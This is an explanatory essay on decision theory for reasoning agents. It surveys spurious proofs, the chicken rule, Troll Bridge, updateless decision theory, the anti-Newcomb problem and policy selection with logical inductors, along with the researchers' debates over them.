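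The EDT agent could avoid this problem if it were slightly uncertain about its own choice. Let q be the probability it assigns to choosing $100. When p and q are both small, the probability that a ray is responsible if it ends up with $100 is about p/(p + q). The expected cost of the check-up equals the extra $99 when this probability is 9.9%, so the agent prefers $100 if q is more than about nine times p. If rays hit one decision in a million, an agent that explores once in 100,000 decisions will therefore choose $100, but one that explores once in a billion will still treat $100 as a near-certain sign of damage.

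Comparing attempts works because the ray strikes after the agent has chosen. If the ray instead struck the part of the agent that chooses, even attempting to take $100 would be a sign of damage, and an agent that was sure it would choose $1 when healthy would again choose $1.

### Spurious proofs

Agents that reason by proof can get stuck in a similar way even when there is no risk of damage. Suppose an agent has its own code and a complete description of its surroundings. For each action, it tries to prove a statement of the form "if I take this action, I get utility u". It then takes the action with the highest u.

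In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can also prove that taking the action would give 0, or a million, or anything else. These proofs are called spurious because they don't depend on what the action would lead to.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how a spurious proof can make an agent take 5 in the five-and-ten problem, with payoffs of 5 and 10. The agent must know something about the order of its own search: if a proof exists that taking 10 gives 0, it will find that proof before any other about taking 10. It can then reason as follows:

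1. Taking 5 gives 5.
2. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes 5.
3. Then there is a proof that it doesn't take 10, and so a proof that if it takes 10, it gets 0.
4. The agent will find that proof first, compare 5 with 0, and take 5.
5. So if there is a proof that the agent takes 5, it does take 5.

By Löb's theorem, step 5 means there is a proof that the agent takes 5. The agent therefore finds the spurious proof about 10 and takes 5. The statement it proved, "If it takes 10, it gets 0", is true in the logical sense because it never takes 10.

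Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out this problem. Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2012) then worked out a formal example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent looks at consequences, it checks each action for a proof that it won't take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action at once.

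As long as the agent's logic proves only true statements, the agent never has to carry out this threat. If it proved that it wouldn't take 10, it would take 10, and it would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, and the spurious proof about 10, which depends on one, can't be constructed. The agent then finds the ordinary proofs that taking 5 gives 5 and taking 10 gives 10, and takes 10.

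Benson-Tilsen considered simple agents that differ only in the order in which they search for proofs, and proved that only one order guarantees the best result. The agent must begin by looking, for every action, for a proof that the action gives the highest possible utility. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because an agent that had proved it wouldn't take an action would immediately conclude that the action gives the highest utility and want to take it.

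Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory. The agent sabotages its own self-knowledge, and nobody has shown that it would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. The obvious version, "take any action that has probability 0", may raise the probability only to an infinitely small number, at least in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

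The rule also protects an agent only when the agent is evaluating its own choices. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using a proof-searching program to find the best action for a machine that always outputs "Low". The possible outputs High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The program can prove that the machine doesn't output Medium, so it can also prove that if the machine outputs Medium, the result is 3. It may then recommend Medium. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent. If not, it is hard to say how complicated a program must be before we can sensibly ask what would happen if it chose differently.

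### Troll Bridge

An agent that avoids spurious proofs can still reason its way into rejecting a good action. Sam Eisenstat discovered how this happens, and Demski presented the result as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent wants to cross a bridge where a troll lives. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, such as faulty logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than an explosion.

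In the first version, faulty logic means inconsistent logic. A formal system is inconsistent if it proves both a statement and its opposite, in which case it proves everything. The payoffs are:

- +10 if the agent crosses and its logic is consistent
- −10 if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent
- 0 if the agent doesn't cross

The agent reasons with the standard axioms of arithmetic. Most people who have thought about these axioms believe they are consistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe. But the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

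The argument is easiest to follow for a very simple agent, like the one in Eisenstat's post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It crosses if it finds a proof that crossing gives +10, and otherwise it stays. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
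3. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing gives +10, so there is a proof of that as well.
4. Crossing can't give both −10 and +10, so the two proofs together yield a proof that the agent doesn't cross. But the system can also check that the agent's search succeeds, which yields a proof that it does cross. The system is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
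6. So, given a proof of C, the agent gets −10 if it crosses. In other words, if there is a proof of C, then C is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of C.

The agent concludes that crossing gives −10, and stays where it is.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. The agent ought to be unsure whether the bridge would hold, but it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. It resembles an EDT agent that gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of an illness it may already have. Demski doesn't object to the decision itself, because an agent that acts only on proof can't be expected to trust a bridge whose safety it can't prove.

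### Agents that weigh risks

An agent that uses probabilities doesn't need proof that the bridge is safe. If it thought that there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski shows that such an agent can still refuse to cross. It assigns probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and 0 to whatever its logic refutes, and it applies these rules in order:

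- If the probability that it crosses is 0, cross.
- If the probability that it doesn't cross is 0, don't cross.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

The first two rules are a probabilistic version of the chicken rule. In this version of the problem, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

Suppose there is a proof that crossing gives −10, and the agent crosses anyway. The agent was certain that crossing gives −10 and staying gives 0, so it can't have crossed to maximize expected utility. It must have followed the first rule, and the troll therefore blows up the bridge. Thus, if there is a proof that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10. As before, it follows by Löb's theorem that there is such a proof.

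The size of the loss hardly matters, because the agent assigns zero probability to a safe crossing. Even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001, the agent would stay, although crossing would be worthwhile if the probability of a safe crossing were above about one in ten million.

Experience may not help either. Demski considers an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and occasionally explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Exploring isn't a good reason to cross, so the troll blows up the bridge in those rounds too. A similar proof then shows that crossing gives −10. Demski says, without giving the details, that an agent using a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again.

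A simple value-based learner might also fail to cross, because the bridge blows up whenever it crosses to explore. But if its first estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it crosses from the start because of that estimate, gets 10 each time and keeps crossing. It doesn't reason about its own code, so it won't find a proof against crossing.

### Is the agent's reasoning sound?

One commenter on Demski's post thought the first agent was being sensible. The commenter reasoned that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up.

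Demski answered with a chess example in which a player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would fail to carry out the checkmate, so she decides against the move. She should work out the move's consequences without first assuming that making it would show that she is a poor player.

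The commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day, and who has just made several stupid moves, is right to avoid plans that need great skill. Demski conceded this but still thought it a mistake to call a move stupid only because bad moves would follow it, while expecting those bad moves only because the move is stupid.

The defence works for the first version, in which the agent needs proof. That agent can't prove that the bridge is safe and would never knowingly take a risk, so it has an independent reason to stay. The defence doesn't work for the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk. That agent's only reason for thinking that crossing would be a malfunction is an argument that assumes it already has a proof that crossing is bad.

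Another commenter argued that the agent can't rule out an inconsistency in its logic. If its code implies that it won't cross and it crosses anyway, its logic really is inconsistent. Demski didn't reject in principle the idea that an agent could control whether its logic is consistent, but he found it absurd for the agent to be certain of an explosion only because, in a sense, it is certain of one. The belief also leaves the agent worse off.

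Both sides may be right about different questions. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because a healthy agent with that code would have stayed off it. Another commenter argued that this inference is right for an observer, but that the agent shouldn't use it to decide whether to cross.

The proof also depends on small details of the code. A commenter called Stuart pointed out that the original argument fails if the agent crosses by default when its search finds nothing. Demski replied that the troll could then treat crossing by default as another dumb reason, although he hadn't checked the new proof in detail. Changing the troll's rule to suit each agent makes the test seem less neutral. Demski accepts that the troll should punish only reasons that supporters of the agent's decision theory would call bad. Some supporters of proof-based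 agents reject the test because they think the agent can reasonably believe that its action can affect whether its logic is consistent.

### Removing the chicken rule

All of Demski's examples involve some version of the chicken rule, counting random exploration as one. An agent without the rule would have no such dumb reason for crossing, but it would again be vulnerable to spurious proofs. Demski considers spurious proofs much more common than troll bridges, so removing the rule makes sense only if something else can block those proofs.

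One idea was to compare the lengths of proofs. A spurious proof usually has to include a derivation of what the agent will do, which makes it long, so the shorter of two conflicting proofs might show the real consequence of an action. According to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, researchers discussed this idea at a workshop and nicknamed it the "trolljecture".

Eisenstat devised the original Troll Bridge example to refute the trolljecture. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs up to length n. The length of the proof that crossing is bad grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that crossing gives 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and cross. The shorter proof therefore gives the wrong answer. Another of Eisenstat's counterexamples refuted a revised version of the trolljecture.

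In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Jessica Taylor gives a remedy for agents that use probabilities. She observes that the belief "I will certainly take 5" is extremely unstable, because once the agent gives any probability to taking 10, it can correctly calculate what taking 10 would bring. Her agent therefore accepts a belief about itself only if that belief is the limit of a sequence of nearly accurate beliefs that give every action nonzero probability. Taylor proves that this agent always takes 10, without having to explore.

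Taylor's remedy doesn't help an EDT agent in the cosmic-ray problem if the agent conditions on the amount it ends up with. As q approaches 0, a ray becomes the most likely explanation for taking $100, so the belief "I will take $1" passes the test. Taylor also left open whether some version of Troll Bridge would defeat her agent.

### Judging an action without presuming damage

If an action could be a sign of damage, the agent could try to work out the action's consequences on the assumption that nothing is wrong. Eisenstat's explanation of what goes wrong at the bridge supports this. The agent supposes that it crosses and infers that its search must have found a proof. But the search causes the crossing, so the agent is reasoning from effect to cause. CDT prevents this by cutting the links between an action and its causes when evaluating the action. Eisenstat points out that nobody knows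 how to make the same cut in a logical argument.

Demski suggests that an agent should learn the consequences of its actions from what happens when it takes them. An agent that has crossed many bridges safely could still expect +10 from crossing, even with a proof that crossing implies −10. A commenter worried about an agent that can ignore something it has proved. Demski replied that any solution has to accept this, because any agent whose expectations follow every proven implication will fail Troll Bridge.

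This seems right about established habits, but an agent needs safe crossings before it can learn from them. If it crosses only when it explores, every crossing it sees ends in an explosion. It needs to start with some optimism about crossing, as the simple learner does.

An agent that never presumed damage would miss real faults. In the cosmic-ray problem, an agent that chose $1 and finds itself holding $100 should go for the check-up. It can ignore the possibility of damage while it compares its options, then use the result as evidence once it has acted. This requires it to remember what it chose, but a ray could damage its memory too.

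### Does uncertainty help?

Several commenters thought that an agent unsure of its own reasoning would simply cross. With a rule of thumb that 99% of crossings are safe, it would expect a good result and need no proof. Demski answered that proofs still hold for an uncertain agent, so once it finds the proof, its confidence in an explosion rises to 100%. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* also argues that uncertainty does little to help, because the agent would still judge an action by what it could infer from having chosen it.

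One commenter objected that a real agent can find only some of the proofs that exist, so it might cross even though the harmful proof exists, just because it hasn't found it. Demski replied that Löb's theorem has a version for limited searches, which needs extra assumptions, and he agreed that a limited search won't always find the right proof. An agent that hasn't thought enough can therefore avoid the problem for a time, but more thinking may bring it back.

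The agent could also deliberately stop thinking early. It might reason that it is generally reasonable, conclude that it will probably be fine, and cross before it thinks of anything worse. Demski objects that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other conclusions are still unreliable. It would also need some way of knowing when to stop.

Another proposal was to let the agent erase a harmful line of thought and start again. Demski doubts that this would restore the agent's ignorance, since it might guess what it had erased from the fact that it was now thinking along a different path. Erasing a thought can also harm the agent. Suppose a predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent at some point works out that the predictor is doing this. An agent that works this out and then erases the thought will face the punishment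 without knowing which action earns the reward.

### Policy-dependent source code

All these remedies keep the agent's code fixed and ask what would happen if it gave a different output. In 2020, Taylor questioned whether that makes sense. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A outputs X. The robot still feels that it could have taken Y, but it would be contradictory for A to output Y on those observations, because A's output is as fixed as the result of a sum.

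Taylor answers that if the robot had acted differently, it would have had different code. One program can't produce two different policies, so a robot that takes Y must be running some other program, B, and would have found B rather than A when it looked at its code. This involves no contradiction. Taylor calls the idea policy-dependent source code.

The drawback is that an imagined choice now has implications for the past. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something would have led them to do so. Taylor accepts this. The differences would eventually trace back to a random event, different starting conditions or even different laws of physics.

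The idea handles spurious proofs, which depend on showing that code A never takes 10. An agent that believes it would have different code if it took 10 can accept such a proof and still consider what would happen then, so Taylor thinks it doesn't need the chicken rule. Troll Bridge may still be a problem, depending on which program the agent imagines. If it imagines its own code with a special instruction to cross this bridge, the troll might reasonably consider that a dumb reason to cross.

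Demski mainly objects that the imagined worlds may differ from the real one in ways that should not affect the choice. Suppose an agent has repeatedly chosen between left, which always pays 10, and right, which pays 5. To consider going right, it must imagine a program that would go right despite this experience. Such programs might exist mainly in worlds where going right often pays 100. The agent would then go right, although it has every reason to think that right pays 5 in its own world.

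Demski also describes a series of imagined agents, each with an exception in its code. The tenth goes right once it has had at least ten turns and has gone right on no more than a tenth of them. Suppose rewards vary widely between these agents' worlds, and about one world in ten is far better than the real one. One of the first ten or so agents is then likely to live in such a world. Whenever the real agent has gone left more than about 90% of the time, going right would make it resemble that agent, so it goes right. It would never learn to go left every time, and would average about 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 instead of 10. Demski says he is guessing how such an agent would reason.

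Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is stranger. If an agent that tries to maximise its reward goes right, there are three possible explanations: going right does maximise its reward, it is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser at all. Fixing the code forces the agent to imagine the first, which is the hardest to believe. She admitted that the other two kinds of world might also be strange enough to cause trouble. She also saw a resemblance to the smoking lesion problem, since the agent treats what kind of agent it is as a consequence of its policy. Demski found the idea more plausible afterwards, but still expected it to fail for the reason he had given.

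Taylor gives a good reason to doubt the fixed-code approach, but she doesn't answer the complaint about lucky worlds. An agent shouldn't go right because of a reward it could get only if it were in a different world.

A commenter suggested keeping the imagined world close to the real one by changing the agent's code as little as possible. The new program would be identical to A except that it outputs Y in this one situation. Taylor agreed that this was one form of her idea. It rules out most of the lucky worlds, but the result then depends on what the agent imagines caused the change. A program that is normal except for one reversed choice is just what a cosmic ray would produce. If the agent imagines that a ray made the change, it must also imagine paying for the check-up, and the $100 again appears to be worth −$900. To avoid this, it has to imagine that its programmers wrote the code that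 way.

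## Choosing a policy without knowing which program one is

Taylor's agent assumes that its code would have been different if it had acted differently. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) normally takes its code as given and looks for the policy that would be best for a program with that code.

An agent has to choose a whole policy because choosing each answer separately can go wrong. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes someone who flips a coin, shows an agent the result and lets it choose $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. In Wei Dai's first version of the theory, the agent considers only its answer to the side it sees, and it may take $10 because it expects it would have done the same on the other side. In Dai's revised version, the agent considers both answers together and always takes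 $20.

### Where the agent's code enters the formula

Let π be a policy, o an observation, U the utility and A the agent's own program. The agent follows the policy

π* = argmax over π of E[U | A(o) = π(o) for every o]

To choose a policy, the agent supposes, for each possible policy, that its program gives the outputs the policy prescribes, and estimates the resulting utility. It then adopts the policy with the highest estimate and responds to whatever it observes as that policy prescribes.

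A represents the agent's own code in the decision procedure. The agent needs a description of A, which it can get by quining, to reason hypothetically about A's outputs and to identify what else runs A. An agent that cannot read its code has no description to substitute for A.

Even an agent that can read its code will rarely be able to do this calculation. If it acts ten times and makes one of two possible observations between each action and the next, it could face 1,023 different situations. With two actions available in each, it has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. Alex Appel's *UDT1.01* (2024) points out that no shortcut works in general, because for any policy there is a conceivable environment that rewards that policy and punishes all others. Appel concludes that a practical version of UDT needs assumptions about which environments the agent might face.

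### The anti-Newcomb problem

In *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015), Kosoy argued that an agent should not identify itself by its source code, even if it can read that code. In her anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, without examining the player, and puts the million in box B if that agent would take only box B.

A UDT player recognises its own program in the simulation. It treats this as the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes box B alone and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both boxes. Box B is full because the simulated UDT agent took one box, so the CDT player gets $1,001,000. Kosoy thought something was wrong with the usual definition of UDT, though she didn't conclude that CDT is right. Her reason was that a UDT agent facing this problem would rewrite itself if it could.

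Her remedy is to consider what the agent's builder should have built. The builder knows that the agent is the robot in front of the boxes, and that the simulated agent is a separate agent that shares its code. Changing the robot's design would not change the simulation, so the builder would want the robot to take both boxes. The agent therefore asks "what if the process that built me had produced an agent with these outputs?" instead of "what if my program gave these outputs?" That process could be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent that rewrote itself.

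A predictor could also simulate an agent that follows Kosoy's theory. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the simulated agent's choice in place of the prediction. A player that follows the same theory gets $1,000,000 if the theory recommends box B alone and $1,000 if it recommends both. One commenter thought the right theory should obviously recommend taking box B alone. Kosoy answered that a builder can't change what the theory recommends and therefore can't change what is in box B, so a player that takes both boxes always gets $1,000 more than one that takes B alone. By her standard, a theory is correct if no builder would do better by installing a different one, and only a theory that recommends both boxes meets that standard. The commenter described her criterion as a fixed point and his own as a maximum.

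Kosoy's standard suits someone building one agent in a world where the predictors have already chosen what to simulate. It suits a whole community less well, because if everyone could jointly choose one decision theory for both the agents and the predictors' simulations, they would prefer the one that leaves each player with $1,000,000.

Dai raised a similar issue about an AI built by humans that meets one built by aliens. Each must decide whether to build up arms, with payoffs like the prisoner's dilemma. If most AIs in the universe follow UDT and so cooperate, humans might do better by building an AI that defects. Dai concluded that under Kosoy's theory, the AI's choice would depend on how strongly its designers' decision correlates with the alien designers' decision.

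### Versions that don't need the agent's code

Kosoy's formula refers to the builder rather than A, so an agent could use it without reading its own code. In the simplest version, the agent supposes only that its builder produced something that follows policy π. But an agent with enough computing power might work out that its builder probably produced an agent that uses this formula. If the predictor is simulating such an agent, the player's choice and the simulated agent's choice are correlated again, and the player may go back to taking one box.

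Kosoy's other versions avoid this by having the agent imagine that its builder produced something simpler:

| What the agent imagines its builder produced | Drawback |
|---|---|
| A table with an answer to every possible observation | The table is astronomically large in most real problems |
| A program that waits for a fixed time and then follows a policy | The agent ignores what it has observed while it searches for the policy |
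| A program with a fixed answer to the observation the agent has just made | The agent ignores its answers to other observations, so it fails many problems |

The waiting time in the middle version represents the time the agent spends searching. Without a time limit, the best program might be one that itself searches for the best program, and the search might never end. The last version needs the least computation, but it can fail in cases like the coin example, where the agent's answers to the two sides have to match.

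Kosoy also describes a version in which the agent imagines its own program with one fixed answer added at the start. This version doesn't need an enormous table and still takes other observations into account, but it requires quining. She notes that agents without access to their source code must use the versions in the table instead.

These agents need a model of their builder instead of their code, and that model may be no easier to get. Kosoy thinks it is unrealistic to expect a human programmer to write a formal model of herself into her program. A human agent would presumably need a model of evolution and their own upbringing.

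Dai pointed out another difficulty, which is that an agent with more computing power than its builder can simulate the builder and find out exactly what it produced. If the agent then supposes that the builder produced something else, it is supposing something it knows to be false. Kosoy suggested that the agent could estimate the value of each policy using only as much computation as its builder had, and use its extra power to compare more policies.

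Another commenter worried that agents identified by their origin would no longer cooperate with their copies. Kosoy replied that two such agents still cooperate if their builders are in matching positions, because what one builder produces determines what the other produces. If two agents have the same code only by coincidence, they may not cooperate. She considers this correct, because changing one agent's design would have no effect on the other.

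### Can a predictor punish any theory?

If a predictor can put UDT at a disadvantage by simulating a UDT agent, it could presumably do the same to any theory. One commenter imagined a world in which a proton beam destroys any machine that starts running a particular algorithm. Every algorithm does badly in a world set up to punish it, so failing in such a world doesn't seem like a reason to reject an algorithm.

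Kosoy replied that the proton beam penalizes the agent for its algorithm, whatever the agent decides. She wants a theory that does best in decision-determined problems, where the payoff depends only on the agent's decisions. The anti-Newcomb problem is one of these, because any player that takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, whatever code it runs.

Kosoy admitted that a similar objection arises within this class. A predictor could simulate an agent that follows the best theory, whatever that is, and penalise any player who makes the same choice. An agent that followed the theory deterministically would always lose. Her solution is for the agent to choose each option with equal probability, so that no other player can do better.

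A predictor could instead penalise a particular set of odds. If the player knows which odds the predictor penalises, it can use different ones. In the hardest case, the predictor runs both the player and an agent that follows the best theory many times, and penalises the player if its odds match the other agent's. Kosoy's solution needs a secret source of random bits that the player shares with its copies, like a password from its builder.

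The commenter who had raised the problem of odds objected that a secret password defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy answered that the remaining problems still include Newcomb's problem and form a much wider class than those CDT is designed for. She has a good answer to the proton beam, but her answer to the hardest case is less useful to an agent that can't inspect itself, because it could not easily check that it has a password or that nobody else can read it.

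### Finding oneself in a world model

Kosoy's builder knows where the agent is, but an agent may have to find this out for itself. Caspar Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction* (2017) describes an agent with five equally likely models of the world. Two contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that observes what this agent has just observed. The agent rules out all three and gives each of the other two a probability of one half.

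An agent can easily tell that a world full of rocks contains no instance of itself. In general, it is harder to decide whether some arrangement of atoms is an instance of the agent, and the answer can determine what the agent should do. Oesterheld illustrates this with two problems.

In the first example, two similar agents sit in separate rooms, each with a button. If agent 1 presses her button, both agents gain 1, and if agent 2 presses hers, both lose 50. The player is certain that agent 1 is an instance of her, but she may not be certain that agent 2 is. If she counts both as instances of her and thinks she is equally likely to be either, the expected value of pressing under CDT is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5, so she doesn't press. If she counts only agent 1, the expected value is +1, so she presses. Under EDT, she doesn't press in either case, as long as the two agents' choices are strongly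 correlated.

The second problem affects EDT too. Two possible worlds each contain one agent with a button, but only one of the worlds is real. Pressing gains 1 in world 1 and loses 50 in world 2. If the player counts both agents as possible instances of herself, she shouldn't press. If she counts only the agent in world 1, she concludes from her own existence that world 1 is real, so she presses.

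Oesterheld doubts that there is always a fact about whether a physical process runs a given algorithm. Very different programs can give the same results, so matching the agent's outputs may not be enough to make a process an instance of the agent.

Oesterheld's alternative lets an EDT agent choose without locating itself in the world. The agent pretends to be an extra, non-physical entity that exists in every possible world, and chooses the action that correlates with the best outcomes in those worlds. It therefore only needs to know what its choices correlate with. The drawback is that the agent never learns anything from its own existence. In the second button problem, it always refuses to press, even if world 2 obviously contains no agent like it. A CDT agent can't use this method, because an entity outside the physical world has no physical effects.

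Dai replied that the original UDT already worked much like this. Oesterheld agreed that the idea wasn't new, but thought his version was easier to define precisely.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a formal test of which programs a universe runs, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) explains and revises it. Roughly, a universe runs a calculation if its physical history is compatible with only one result. For example, if someone types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the history is compatible only with 63. It would be compatible with any answer if nothing in the universe depended on what 7 × 9 is. An agent can apply this test to its own program without assuming that it exists.

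In the 2021 version, an agent could never rule out that additional programs were running. Because it planned for the worst case, it could not treat any action as preventing a program it disliked from running. Kosoy later called this restriction's conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, though the theory was still her best guess. Ogren's definitions remove the restriction. Both versions still describe the agent by its source code, so they help an agent that knows its program but not where the program is running. People usually know where they are but don't know their own program.

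### CDT for an agent that may be a simulation

If a predictor makes its forecast by simulating the player, the player can't tell whether it is the real player or the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate what happens when a CDT agent takes this possibility into account. In Newcomb's problem, a simulated player that takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. A real player that takes one box loses $1,000. If the agent considers both equally likely, taking one box is better by

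0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With s for the probability of being the simulation, CDT recommends one box whenever s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The probability s that one is the simulated player is harder to determine when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills box B at random, and on tails it simulates the player and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. This predictor is right 75% of the time. One approach divides the probability equally between heads and tails, then divides the tails half equally between the real and simulated players, so s is one quarter. Another approach, generalised thirding, gives each player a probability in proportion to the expected number of such players. The real player on heads, the real player on tails and the simulated player on tails then each get one third, so s is one third. CDT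 recommends taking one box on either approach.

When everything that depends on the agent's choice is an exact copy of the agent, a 1997 theorem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein implies that CDT with generalised thirding always permits the policy judged best beforehand. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to parts of the world that are not exact copies, provided that small changes in the agent's policy lead to small, smooth changes in how those parts behave. They treat an inexact copy as if it ran some number of simulations of the agent and combined the results. The agent doesn't need to know its own code for this, but it must know how the other parts of the world respond to its policy.

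CDT may also permit bad policies, as in the example of the twins Dorothea and Theodora. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora chooses twice, forgetting her first choice before making the second. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can randomise, and she expects Theodora's chance of cooperating each time to rise with her own along a certain curve. CDT permits three policies for Dorothea: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. The last is the best possible policy, worth about 2.19 to her, but cooperating 36% of the time is the worst, worth about 1.68.

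Cooper and colleagues also prove that the approach can fail when behaviour changes abruptly, as with a predictor that fills the box only if the chance of one-boxing is above 90%. For at least one problem of this kind, they show that no reasonable set of beliefs about being a copy leads CDT to permit the best policy.

### When the agent already knows too much

An agent that has already learned something it should ignore will find it hard to identify the policy that was best as judged beforehand. Garrabrant described this as the second major obstacle to building a decision theory on logical inductors, which are algorithms that set probabilities through a market. In his example, an agent can take 5 or 10 and knows a secret bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A powerful predictor knows everything relevant except the bit. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if the predictor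 expects that it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0.

Suppose the bonus is 100. An agent that always takes 10 gets 10. One that takes 10 when the bit is 1 and 5 when it is 0 gets, on average,

½ × (10 + 100) + ½ × 5 = 57.5

But an agent that knows the bit won't follow the second policy. If the bit is 0, no bonus is available, so it has no reason to take 5. If the bit is 1, it can't change what it would have done had the bit been 0. It takes 10 either way and misses the bonus.

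Garrabrant compares this to keeping secrets. Someone who refuses to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide is slightly worse off socially, but their silence reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Poker players often face similar choices.

An agent with an ordinary prior could choose its policy using the probabilities it had before it learned the value of a bit. This doesn't work if the bit is the result of a calculation, such as whether a distant digit of π is even, and the agent is a logical inductor. The inductor doesn't start from a prior and update it on evidence, so it could only go back to its early daily prices, which are crude.

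### Choosing a policy early

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed using those early prices anyway. To make a decision on day n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor up to a much earlier day, f(n).
2. It uses the prices on that day to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. Here a policy is a program that takes the prices on day n and returns an action.
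3. It runs the inductor up to day n and gives those prices to the policy.

For example, if f(n) is the natural logarithm of n, an agent deciding on day 1,000,000 chooses its policy using prices from about day 14. The agent also tries random policies occasionally, which solves the five-and-ten problem by letting it learn from experience what each policy leads to instead of working it out from its code.

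The method also works in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on tails. Agents that would pay gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, but an agent that has already seen tails can only lose by paying. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. The early prices don't yet reflect the digit, so the agent chooses a policy of paying. By day n the agent knows the digit, but it follows the policy and pays.

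In another problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor in Newcomb's problem and can work out whether box B is full. It is then tempted to take both boxes, which the predictor can expect. But if the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor has enough computing power to repeat that choice. The agent does best to choose a policy of taking only box B, which the predictor then fills.

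Demski's agent also resists a form of blackmail. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $10,000. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter if either the house has termites or the owner will respond to the letter by paying $100, but not both. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. Owners who would pay lose $199 on average, since 99% of them get the letter and pay while the rest have termites, compared with $100 for owners who wouldn't pay. Demski's agent compares these policies before any letter arrives, so it chooses not to pay.

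The outcome depends on how early day f(n) is. If the agent chooses its policy too early, the market's prices are still unreliable and it may commit itself to a bad policy. If it chooses too late, it already knows the digit of π and won't pay. Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier day to decide how to use the prices on day f(n). Martín Soto replied that this adds protection against learning too much, but also relies more on an earlier, less reliable stage of the market. Soto thinks no general rule can remove this trade-off, because the agent would already have to know which information to ignore.

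Demski called the method a "dirty hack" that provides little insight. It also appears to fail the Troll Bridge problem no matter how slowly f grows, because for large enough n the market finds the proof against crossing by day f(n). Paul Christiano doubted this argument, and Demski agreed that it needed checking.

### Information the agent cannot plan for

Demski's agent plans how to respond to later prices, but it can't plan how to respond to the calculations it uses to choose the policy. Appel distinguishes plannable observations, for which an agent can prepare a response, from unplanned ones. An agent can plan what to do if a traffic light turns red, but its own estimate of how much good a policy would do is usually unplanned, because it gets that estimate only by thinking. The agent could prepare responses to its estimates too, but choosing those responses would require further estimates.

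An agent has to decide when to follow its earlier plans and when to reconsider them. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* gives the standard argument for waiting, which is that a later choice can use more information. The argument assumes that the agent expects choosing an action later to be worth at least as much as committing to it now. This is false if another player can see the agent's commitments but can't foresee its later choices, or if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong.

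Appel's proposed rule uses different beliefs for different effects of an action:

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on the past, which arise when somebody predicted the action, it uses the beliefs it had before the predicted action made a difference.
- For effects on what would have happened if things had gone differently, it uses the last beliefs it had before learning how they went.

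In counterfactual mugging, the last of these means the agent's beliefs just before it learned how the coin landed, so the agent pays. The rule also corrects for errors that the earlier agent expected its later self to make. Earlier beliefs do not always prevail. For example, an agent that made a promise when one life was at stake might break it after discovering that keeping it would endanger the whole world.

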